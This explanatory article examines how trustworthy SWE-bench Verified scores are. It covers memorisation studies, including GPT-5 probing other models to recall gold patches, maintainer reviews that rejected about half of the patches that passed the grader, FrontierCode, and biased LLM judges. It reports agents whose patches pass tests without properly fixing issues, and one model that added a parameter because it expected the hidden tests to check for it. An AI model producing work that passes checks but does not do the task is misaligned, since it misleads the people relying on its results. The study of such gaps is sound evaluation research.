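Anthropic uses a more flexible comparison. For Claude Mythos Preview, it had a Claude model compare each patch with the gold patch and estimate the probability of memorisation, from 0 to 1. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of that part of the system card, the Claude model looks for signs such as identical comments and discounts similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every task flagged for any of the models it was comparing. With a threshold of 0.7, this removed 8–15% of the tasks in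 the three SWE-bench sets it used and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The published lead on Verified was 13.1 points, so most of it remained. Scale Labs notes that Anthropic also screened these sets for signs of memorisation when it released Opus 4.7.

Such a filter works better for comparing models than for correcting a score. Patches that resemble the gold patch nearly always pass, so the filter mostly removes successes. If an agent resolved 400 of 500 tasks and the filter removed 50 of those successes, its score would fall from 80% to 77.8% (350 of 450) even if it had memorised nothing.

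### What GPT-5 got other models to reveal

When a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for the tasks. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites one such search, which found 10.6% of the Verified tasks and 8.7% of the original set in the training data of StarCoder, an open model for code. The paper also cites a finding that 94% of the issues in the original set are older than the training cutoffs of the most common models.

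The large companies don't publish their training data, so others have to question the models to learn what they have seen. In an analysis published in February 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to find out what information about the task it could draw from the other model. It could change its questions and instructions, and write the first words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

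OpenAI concluded that all three models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. It published one example for each model, and some of the examples are more convincing than others.

The clearest example is Gemini's response to django-11099, a task about usernames that end in a line break. GPT-5 gave Gemini only the task's identifier, and Gemini described the problem and reproduced the gold patch exactly, including the line numbers. This is hard to explain unless Gemini had been exposed to the fix.

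GPT-5.2 received a hint for django-11451, which asks Django not to query the database when a login has no username. It named the right function and wrote the same new condition as the developers, but put it before the lines that look for the username under another name, such as an email address. The developers put it after those lines. With GPT-5.2's patch, nobody could log in to a site that passes the username under another name. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but the model had labelled it as approximate, and it probably would not have passed the existing tests.

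Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of Astropy's code and the comment above them word for word. The gold patch deletes these lines, so they are in the repository that every agent receives. GPT-5's question had also included the fact that the issue was about stopping the behaviour they cause. The example proves that Opus had memorised part of Astropy, but not that it had memorised the fix.

OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 tasks the probe succeeded on. Even a full count would not show how many points memory adds to a score. GPT-5 had the answer and 15 attempts to elicit it from the model, while an agent gets only the issue and the code. With only those, the model may not recall the fix, or it may be able to write the fix without recalling it. The same probe on SWE-bench Pro found fewer and weaker cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch.

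### The parameter `edit_only`

Memory helps most when the hidden tests require something the issue doesn't mention. In django-14725, the developers added an `edit_only` parameter, which lets people edit existing records through a set of web forms without creating new ones. The tests use that name, but the task description doesn't explicitly ask for it. `get_annotation` in pylint-4551 is a similar case.

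GPT-5.2 passed. Its reasoning described an `edit_only` parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and the code it was given as possibly older. It added the parameter because the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django introduced `edit_only` in version 4.1, and OpenAI thinks the model learned this from the release notes.

The model could do this without having been trained on the benchmark or the gold patch. Release notes are ordinary documentation, which developers of coding models have good reason to include in training, so removing copies of SWE-bench from the training data would not have prevented it.

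OpenAI presents this case alongside the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. If the model solved all 31 from memory, memory would account for 6.2 points of its score, though some of the solutions may have been good guesses. The total effect could be larger, since memory could help with fair tasks too. However, memory also helps the model avoid some false fails.

### Naming the faulty file

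Another way to test memory is to withhold the code. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only an issue's text and the name of its repository, and asked which file needed editing. They counted an answer as correct if it named any file in the gold patch. They repeated the test with other tasks from the original set, with newer issues from the same projects, and with issues from seven other popular Python projects, such as NumPy and pandas.

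The table shows results averaged over the ten models. The last column covers only issues that don't contain a file path or an import statement, either of which could reveal the answer.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Correct file | Correct file, no path in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 67% | 59% |
| Rest of the original set | 200 | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 50% | 39% |
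| Other popular projects | 245 | 50% | 37% |

OpenAI's o3 did best on Verified, with 76%. Liang and colleagues think the results reflect memorisation of both the specific tasks in Verified and the twelve projects.

The evidence for the first is weak. Models score only 2 or 3 points higher on Verified than on the rest of the original set, and the 2024 review could explain that gap, because it removed tasks with unclear issues, which should make the file easier to guess. The evidence for the second is weaker still. If the models mainly knew these twelve projects unusually well, they should do better on new issues from them than on issues from other projects, but their scores on the two are almost the same.

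The large gap is between old and new issues from the same projects. This is consistent with the model having memorized fixes, since the older bugs and their fixes have had more time to spread across the internet. The newer bugs could also be in less familiar places, or in files that developers have added or moved since the model's training.

In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also occur in the developers' version. Claude Opus 4 reached 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other projects. The higher score on Verified is a clear sign that the model was exposed to the older code. But most of a typical function is the same before and after the fix, so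 a model can score well by remembering the buggy version, which every agent can read when it takes the benchmark.

A third experiment came closer to testing whether the models had already seen the fix itself. The models saw only the lines before a changed passage and had to continue them. For 11.7% to 31.6% of the Verified tasks, depending on the model, at least one continuation exactly matched the developers' new code. The paper gives no results for this test on unseen projects, so it isn't clear how many of these matches were short, predictable lines.

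Prathifkumar and colleagues also asked models to name the edited files, and compared the results on Verified with those on 500 issues from BeetleBox and two monthly sets from SWE-rebench. They report that the models were six times better on Verified at finding these files from the issue alone.

| What the model had, and what counted | Verified | BeetleBox | SWE-rebench, January 2025 | SWE-rebench, September 2025 |
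|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue only, named every edited file | 65.0% | 12.2% | 17.4% | 12.0% |
| Issue only, named at least one | 72.8% | 43.0% | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| Issue and list of files, named every edited file | 76.0% | 21.0% | 43.1% | 28.0% |
| Issue and list of files, named at least one | 83.6% | 68.6% | 87.2% | 74.0% |

The largest gap is in the first row. On Verified, a model that names one correct file has usually named them all, probably because most fixes are in a single file. On the other sets it usually hasn't, so their fixes probably involve more files. The first row therefore reflects differences in task difficulty as much as memory.

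The last row is mostly free of this problem, and the gap there nearly disappears. Claude 3.5 did slightly better on the January 2025 issues than on Verified, even though those issues are newer than the training cutoff the paper gives for it. The paper nevertheless states that results on Verified are always significantly better. Providing a list of files helps far more on the newer sets, which suggests that much of the model's advantage on Verified came from being able to name the files without a list, and an agent can get that list with one command.

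### How many points does memory add?

Agents can fail a task even when the model has seen the fix in training. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 Verified tasks that none of the ten best agents had resolved, although the fixes were probably in the training data. In 16 of them, the main problem was finding the right place in the code. One fix required changing a single line in a Django function that returns a time zone's name, but an agent rewrote a different function. All ten agents resolved another 61 tasks whose fixes were probably not in the training data. In about a third of those, the issue hinted at the solution.

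Their method gives the strongest estimate of how much contamination raises scores. It checks whether the project was in the model's training data, and whether the fix was still in the project's code at that data's cutoff date. It doesn't compare the agent's patch with the gold patch.

To answer the first question, Wu, He and colleagues give the model the start of code snippets that are repeated within the project but rare elsewhere, and count how often it completes them exactly. Suppose a model that has never seen a project completes each snippet with probability P₀. The chance that it would get at least k of n right is:

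p = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) · P₀ⁱ · (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i snippets from n. With P₀ = 0.08 and 30 snippets, six or more correct completions would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Every closed model tested completed enough snippets correctly to show familiarity with all twelve projects.

The answer to the second question therefore determines which tasks count as contaminated. The researchers compare the gold patch with the last version of the project before the model's training cutoff. If the code has changed too much to compare directly, they put the newer code into the old version and run the task's tests. On three open models with known training data, this step caught 98% of the contaminated Verified tasks and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones.

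For most of the ten best agents as of October 2025, 174 of the 500 tasks were clean. The agents' scores on the clean tasks were 5.2% to 11.8% lower in relative terms, or 6.4 percentage points lower on average. But the clean tasks are also harder, with 14% estimated to take 1 to 4 hours, compared with 8% of all tasks in Verified.

We can correct for this with the paper's own counts. Let N_g be the number of Verified tasks in time group g, and c_g the share of clean tasks in that group that the agent resolved. Its adjusted score is:

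S = Σ (N_g / 500) · c_g

This is the score the agent would get if it did as well on every task as on clean tasks with the same time estimate.

| Agent | All 500 tasks | Clean tasks | Clean tasks, adjusted | Points lost after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% | 1.2 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% | 4.1 |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.4% | 62.1% | 65.1% | 5.3 |
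| Average of the ten best | 73.4% | 67.0% | 70.2% | 3.3 |
| Best entry with GPT-4 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% | 7.4 |

So the harder mix of tasks accounts for about half of the average drop. For the leading agents of 2025, a drop of 3.3 points remains. Because there are so few clean tasks, chance alone gives this figure a standard error of roughly 2.6 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 8 points.

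Other errors could make the estimate too low or too high. The method checks only code, so some of the clean tasks may not be clean. It would miss a model trained on release notes that describe `edit_only`, or on an older copy of the project that contains the fix. The true effect would then be larger. But the developers later removed or rewrote the fix for every clean task, and code that needs frequent rewriting may be harder to repair than its time estimate suggests, which would make the true effect smaller.

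Wu, He and colleagues also report that the relative drop shrank from 42.5% for GPT-4 to 5.2% for the best agent of 2025. They take this as a sign that newer models generalise better. That may be right, but stronger agents also lose less when tasks get harder, so the drop would have shrunk even without contamination.

The method can show little about the models of 2026. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, so even if all 15 were among 174 clean tasks, it would have resolved 91.4% of those. A model that remembered every fix and a model that could work out every fix would both score close to 100% on the full set. The clean tasks can distinguish the two models only if no solutions to those tasks were available to them.

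## Passing patches put before the projects' maintainers

A patch that passes the tests still needs a maintainer's approval before it can be merged. In a March 2026 study by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed agents' patches much as they would ordinary pull requests. They rejected more than half of the patches that had passed the grader.

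### The review

The researchers were Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They recruited four maintainers by email, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if other reviewers rated their work highly. The three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks, and the models pass about as often on these as on the full set.

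The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models with its older scaffold: the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, of which 265 had passed the grader and 31 had failed.

METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. On GitHub, the maintainers either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. They also estimated each patch's progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. They knew that some patches came from humans, but not who had written each one.

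Some of the rules favoured the agents. METR deleted leftover debugging files, since nobody had told the agents to remove them, and asked the maintainers not to object to missing tests. But the maintainers had to review the patches without their project's usual automatic checks, knowing only that the patches had passed a test-based grader.

The maintainers reviewed several patches for the same issue, which could have made them stricter or more lenient as they went on. METR checked for this and found no sign of it.

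### A baseline for strictness

Maintainers disagree with each other, and a strict one might reject good work whoever wrote it. To measure this, METR included 47 randomly chosen gold patches in the review. The projects had merged all of them years earlier, but the maintainers now accepted only 68%.

METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. The grader's scores need no adjustment, because every gold patch passes the grader.

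On average, the grader's score was 34.9 percentage points above the unadjusted merge rate and 24.2 points above the adjusted one. These two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If m is the unadjusted merge rate, then:

m / 0.68 − m = 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7, so m ≈ 22.7

| Average over the five models | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Passed the grader | about 58% |
| Maintainers would merge | about 23% |
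| Maintainers would merge, adjusted | about 33% |

The maintainers would have merged about 39% of the passing patches, or 58% after the adjustment. METR concludes that roughly half would not be merged even after the adjustment, which is slightly more than the 42% these averages imply.

The baseline is the least certain part of the calculation. With only 47 gold patches, the true baseline acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the adjusted gap would still be large, at about 16 to 30 points.

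A maintainer might also recognise a gold patch, since it is now part of the code they look after. That would raise the baseline and make the agents look worse than they should. And a gold patch is usually the final version of a pull request, after other developers have commented on it, while the agent's patch is a first draft.

METR also tried a softer standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the gold patches met this standard. The models' scores were still roughly half of their scores from the grader, so the result doesn't depend on maintainers rejecting patches that needed only minor changes.

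### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers sorted their objections into three main kinds: the patch didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or it worked but was badly written, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. Patches with either of the first two faults are false passes, like those that other researchers exposed by adding tests, but here the evidence is a maintainer's reading of the code rather than a failing test.

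Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its patches also passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. They accepted few more from Claude Opus 4. Many of its patches passed the grader where its predecessor's had failed, but maintainers rejected them for poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.

The three models had nearly the same number of passing patches: 61 for GPT-5, 60 for Claude Opus 4 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models, a difference that someone choosing between them for a real project would not see in the resolve rates.

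### Are merge rates rising too?

METR fitted a straight line to each set of scores. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the grader's score, with a standard error of 5.5. METR calls this weak evidence of a difference between the two trends.

| Project | Grader's score minus adjusted merge rate | How much faster the grader's score rose, per year |
|---|---|---|
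| scikit-learn | 18.3 points | −12.1 points |
| Sphinx | 23.3 points | 21.4 points |
| pytest | 43.1 points | 23.7 points |

All three projects show a gap between the grader's score and the merge rate, but in scikit-learn the merge rate rose faster. Leaving out GPT-5, which wasn't the best model on the benchmark when it came out, shrinks the overall difference in trend to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Only one person reviewed pytest's patches, so it is hard to tell whether its gap, the largest of the three, reflects a strict project or a strict reviewer.

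METR also converted the results into time horizons, using the method of Kwa, West and colleagues. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long they take humans.

| Model | Horizon by the grader | Horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
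| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The table supports the conclusion that the choice of judge changes the horizon several-fold, but the precise values are not very reliable. They are based on the annotators' rough time labels, the shortest of which is "under 15 minutes", so a horizon of 2 minutes is a guess about tasks shorter than almost any in the set. One of METR's charts gives the average difference between the columns as 27.5 hours, which must be a mistake for minutes.

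The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes much further, concluding that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Its author based this on predicting each model's merge rate from the other four, and found that a flat line predicted the rates more accurately than METR's rising one.

The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The post reports average squared errors of 0.0129 for the rising line and 0.0100 for the flat one, which correspond to typical errors of about 11 and 10 percentage points. With only five models, a one-point difference means very little. The test also puts any sloping line at a disadvantage, because leaving out the oldest or newest model forces the line to extrapolate. The author fairly points out at the end that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for any model after Claude Sonnet 4.5.

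### Two assumptions

METR counted every patch that failed the grader as one the maintainers would reject. This assumes there are no false fails, though OpenAI's audit had just found dozens of tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. METR's main evidence for the assumption is the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, only one of which turned out to have a false fail.

That sample is small, and METR didn't draw it at random. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. About 42% of the attempts failed the grader, so a rate of 19% would add 8 points to the merge rate, or 12 after the adjustment, which would halve the gap. The share of passing patches that maintainers would merge doesn't depend on this rate.

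The other assumption matters more for conclusions about AI. Each agent had one attempt and never saw a review comment. Normally, when a reviewer requests changes, the contributor improves the patch and resubmits it. An agent could do the same, and many of the quality complaints sound like problems it could fix once told about them.

METR claims only that a resolve rate of 60% doesn't mean an agent can handle 60% of a project's issues unaided. It doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable patches, and it thinks better prompts would probably solve many of the problems. Nor does it claim that the study compares AI with humans on equal terms, or that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

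### Pull requests in the wild

Agents now also submit pull requests to real projects, where the decision to merge has consequences. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fix-related pull requests from five coding agents. Projects merged many of them, but a substantial share stayed open or were closed unmerged. Frequent reasons included failing tests, incomplete fixes, and timing or workflow issues that had little to do with the code.

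Acceptance rates vary widely between agents. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), Copilot had the lowest overall rate of five agents, at 45%, while Codex had the highest in most categories and reached 92% for documentation. These rates can't be used to rank the models, because people choose which jobs to give an agent and may check or correct its work before anyone else sees it.

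Maintainers may also judge a patch differently if they know an AI agent worked on it. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied files that describe which servers and networks to set up. Within the same repository, maintainers merged pull requests less often if an agent's involvement was disclosed, but not if it was undisclosed. Perhaps maintainers look harder at work they know came from an AI, or perhaps developers supervise the disclosed agents less. If the first explanation is right, METR had a good reason to hide who wrote each patch.

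Maintainers let through faulty patches as well. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches in which agents had tried to make programs faster. Nine brought no significant improvement or made things worse, and nearly half of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover. METR's merge rates may therefore still overstate how many fixes are correct.

### FrontierCode

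Hiring maintainers to review every new model's patches would be slow and expensive. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to write down the maintainers' judgement once and reuse it. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, and cite METR's findings as a reason for building the FrontierCode benchmark.

The first version, from June 2026, had 150 tasks from 36 projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote them, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer drew up a list of criteria and marked some as blockers, meaning that they would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. The rest cover things like readability. A patch's score works roughly like this:

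score = 0 if any blocker fails; otherwise, the weighted share of all criteria that the patch meets

Tests check some criteria and a language model judges others. Agents have to write their own tests that fail on the unrepaired code. The grader can also limit which files a patch may touch. If a correct patch uses a different function name from the reference solution, a language model adapts the tests to that name, which would have helped with a case like `get_annotation` in Pylint.

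For each task, the maintainer also tried to get a deliberately wrong solution past the criteria, and then checked that a valid but unusual solution would pass. The 2024 review of Verified did not require this.

One published FrontierCode task asks the agent to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it wherever the program prints a warning. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the same place. Users would see no difference, but if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` prints, each of these warnings would be split between two places. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero. The review comment is sensible, and a contributor could fix the problem in a minute, but FrontierCode doesn't let the agent revise its patch.

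Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores imply about 87% on the easiest 50. Cognition's announcement leads with the 13.4%. Lu and colleagues don't explain how they ranked the tasks by difficulty. If they used models' results, models would score low on the hardest 50 almost by definition.

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a version with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of its criteria concern thoroughness, such as whether a patch also fixes the same bug in a second place that the request doesn't mention. Every model in Cognition's comparison scored lower on the new version.

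| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

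The share of patches that maintainers would merge may differ from the 45.5% score. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share that clears them is at least as high as the score. FrontierCode's standard is also stricter than the projects' own. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged, often because Cognition's checks found subtle faults in the merged code. METR's maintainers were similarly strict with old gold patches, but METR could adjust for that, while FrontierCode's scores aren't adjusted.

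Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because SWE-2 is its own model. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the company's September launch announcement, opened with the model's 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. Six weeks later, Cognition's new version of the benchmark moved SWE-2 from third place in the table to sixth, so the company evidently didn't design that version to favor its own model.

The larger problem is that outsiders can't inspect FrontierCode's tasks, which Cognition keeps private to prevent contamination. Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, but elsewhere in the same announcement they use the 81% for all misclassifications, including correct patches marked as failures. They also don't report how often the grader agrees with a maintainer who reads the same patch. Epoch AI labels FrontierCode "Not enough info" in *FrontierCode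 1.1* and labels Verified "Flawed" on its page for that benchmark.

Other groups have still started to use FrontierCode. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave FrontierCode 2.0 a weight of 15% in its overall index of AI models, and describes it as "graded on whether a repository maintainer would merge the agent's change". The company, not Cognition, runs the benchmark, with three attempts at each of 132 tasks, according to its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*. However, the tasks and criteria are still Cognition's, and no maintainer reads the patches.

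## The verdict as the outcome measure in studies of agents

FrontierCode uses a language model for some of its grading. To measure how reliable such a judge is, researchers need patches that have already been graded another way, and the SWE-bench leaderboard has thousands of them. Many studies similarly treat the "resolved" verdict as ground truth when measuring something else, so their conclusions depend on how often the verdict is wrong and how much it varies by chance.

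### Language models as judges

Software teams often use a language model to compare a new version of their agent with the old one. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested whether a better score means a better agent when the same model judges both. The study used 35 leaderboard submissions, all from mini-SWE-agent, with 250 tasks per submission, for a total of 8,750 patches.

Each judge received the project's name, the issue and the patch, but not the tests or the trajectory, and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. Li planned to use four judges, but Claude Opus 5.5 stopped responding partway through and a few requests to Gemini failed. The main results cover three judges and 8,743 patches. The table gives medians across the 35 agents.

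| Judge | Accepted, of patches that failed the tests | Range across agents | Rejected, of patches that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

The judges recognised most of the passing patches, but two of them also accepted about two thirds of the failing ones.

They were more lenient with stronger agents. Even among failed patches for the same task, they were more likely to accept those from agents with higher resolve rates (rank correlations between 0.76 and 0.87). They accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Li later found the same pattern in eight OpenHands submissions on the same tasks.

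Acceptance was also 38 to 48 points lower on tasks that all the other agents had solved than on tasks that none of them had. The gap was 20 to 24 points after Li adjusted for differences between agents and projects. Li had predicted higher acceptance on tasks that other agents could do, because judges of web agents had accepted more failures on such tasks.

An agent usually ends its work with a message describing the fix, and a confident message might mislead a judge. Li tested this by showing the judges the same patches with and without the message. Including the message changed the rate at which judges accepted failed patches by at most 1.5 points, and didn't always raise it.

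### Judge errors or test errors?

A judge that accepts a failed patch may be right, because the tests also reject some correct patches. These false fails could produce both of Li's patterns. If a task's tests require a function name that the issue doesn't mention, few agents will pass, and many of the rejected patches will be correct. A good judge would accept those patches, so it would accept failed patches most often on tasks that few agents solve. Stronger agents would also write more of these correct patches, so the judge would accept a larger share of their failed patches, even within a single task.

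Li checked this with another model, GPT-5.5, which reviewed 489 of the patches. It was shown the developers' patch and tests, but not the test results or the judges' answers. Of 175 failed patches that at least two judges had accepted, GPT-5.5 classified 41 (23.4%) as correct. For 18 of those 41, it noted that the tests might require more than the issue did.

False fails do not appear to explain why judges favour strong agents. If they did, GPT-5.5 should have sided with the judges more often when the agent was strong, but the correlation was almost zero (−0.003). When Li recalculated the judges' error rates using GPT-5.5's answers, the average false acceptance rate was only 2 to 4 points lower, and it still rose almost as steeply with agent ability.

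So false fails probably explain only a small part of that pattern, although the check was weak. It covered at most five such patches per agent. GPT-5.5 could see the developers' patch, so it may have treated their choices as requirements. It may also have overlooked the same things as the judges. Li had prepared a blind review by two people, but neither had labelled any patches yet. False fails remain a good candidate explanation for the pattern across tasks, and Li lists errors in the test verdicts among several possible causes.

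Some of the judges' rejections may also have been right. Of 175 patches that passed the tests but that most judges rejected, GPT-5.5 agreed with the rejection in 86 cases (49.1%). If any of those 86 are false passes, the last column of the table overstates the judges' mistakes.

### What makes a task hard

In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) tried to predict the verdict from a task's visible features. They used 45,769 tasks from SWE-smith and SWE-rebench, which grade patches by tests much as Verified does. One agent, Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands, had attempted each task about five times. It solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt, 17.7% on only some attempts, and 32.5% on none.

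The researchers measured 54 features of the gold patch, the repository and the issue text, and used them in a statistical model to predict whether the agent would solve a task at least once. The model had an AUC of 0.863, which means it would rank a randomly chosen solved task above a randomly chosen unsolved one 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best predictors were how many lines the gold patch deletes, how many separate places it edits and how far apart these are. With features of the issue text alone, the AUC was only 0.599.

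Clear issues may still matter. The text features describe grammar and length, such as the number of pronouns in a sentence, so they can't show whether an issue leaves out something the tests require. A task with unfair tests also counts as hard here, since the agent never passes it.

Repository features alone reached 0.839, but that figure may be partly misleading. Al-Haque and Johnson split the tasks at random between training and testing, so both groups could contain tasks from the same project. The model may have learned to recognise projects where the agent usually fails, whatever the reason. Testing it on new projects would show how much of the accuracy remains.

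Task difficulty also complicates research on trajectories. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which runs with more Python errors succeeded less often. The errors may have caused the failures, or hard tasks may have caused both. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) addresses this by comparing 19 agents on the same 500 tasks, with 9,374 trajectories in total.

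Two runs of one agent on the same task allow a still closer comparison. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two such runs on django-9296, which asks for a new method in Django's Paginator class. The model wrote the same first 93 tokens both times. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and looked in a single file, while the other continued with "Let me check" and searched a whole directory. The first run later put the method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax, and the second resolved the task. The task's difficulty can't explain the difference in outcome, but one pair of runs isn't enough to prove that the wider search caused it.

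The verdict can also miss differences in how agents work. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) examined 143,209 trajectories and found that agents with nearly equal success can follow consistently different workflows.

### A score from a handful of tasks

Running all 500 tasks is expensive, so Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, tried to estimate an agent's full score from a few tasks. They used the verdicts and trajectories of 107 systems on the leaderboard. To test their method, they treated one system at a time as new and hid the results of all systems that used the same family of models.

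The simplest estimate of a new system's score is the share of the chosen tasks that it solves. An item-response model does better because it accounts for how hard other systems found each task. Johnson and Helm added a third method that uses the trajectories. A language model summarises how the agent understood the issue, found the code, reproduced the bug, made its edits and checked them. The method then predicts the new system's score from the known scores of systems with similar summaries, without grading its patches.

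| Average error, in points | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks solved | 44.2 | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| Item-response model | 12.7 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| Trajectory summaries | 8.1 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| The last two combined | 8.1 | 6.3 | 4.3 |

Always guessing the average score of the other systems gives an error of 13.9 points, so even one trajectory is informative. When two systems were at least 5 points apart, the combined method picked the better one 88% of the time from a single task each. Johnson and Helm assume that each task costs $2, so this comparison costs $4, not counting the summaries.

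This would suit a developer who wants to discard bad versions quickly, but it is not useful for ranking the top of the leaderboard, where the 30 best entries are within 8.8 points of each other.

### The verdict as a risk indicator

AI companies have also used the benchmark to judge whether a model might be dangerous. In 2024, OpenAI used it in its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking severe risks from its models. The ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. OpenAI warned that SWE-bench covered only a narrow part of that level and that other evaluations had to supplement it.

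False fails are a particular problem here because they make a model look less capable than it is, and a company might then release it with too few precautions. False passes and memorised fixes overstate a model's ability.

The hard subset, the 45 tasks estimated to take over an hour, seems most relevant to autonomy. But with so few tasks, a model that resolves half of them could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 65%. The subset also leaves little room to measure further progress, since Claude Opus 5 resolved 90% of the 1-to-4-hour tasks in Vals AI's run.

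OpenAI has since stopped reporting Verified scores, and Anthropic left them out of its September system card, a report on a new model's capabilities and safety. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) examined 57 system cards from seven companies. They say the last Verified score in a flagship model's card appeared in April, but they missed the one in Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5. They also found that only about a third of a card's agent results can be compared with those for the same company's previous flagship model. This makes it hard for outsiders to track a risk over time.

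### Sampling error

The 500 tasks are a sample of the bugs an agent might face. If the agent resolves a share p of n tasks, the standard error, which is the typical distance between that share and the true success rate, is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of an 80% score on 500 tasks is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be up to 3.5 points higher or lower.

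This calculation treats the tasks as independent draws, but they come from only twelve projects, and nearly half come from Django. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) instead gives every project equal weight. For one agent with Claude Opus 4.5, this produces a score of 76.8% and a plausible range from 69.0% to 83.3%, about twice as wide as the range from the simple formula.

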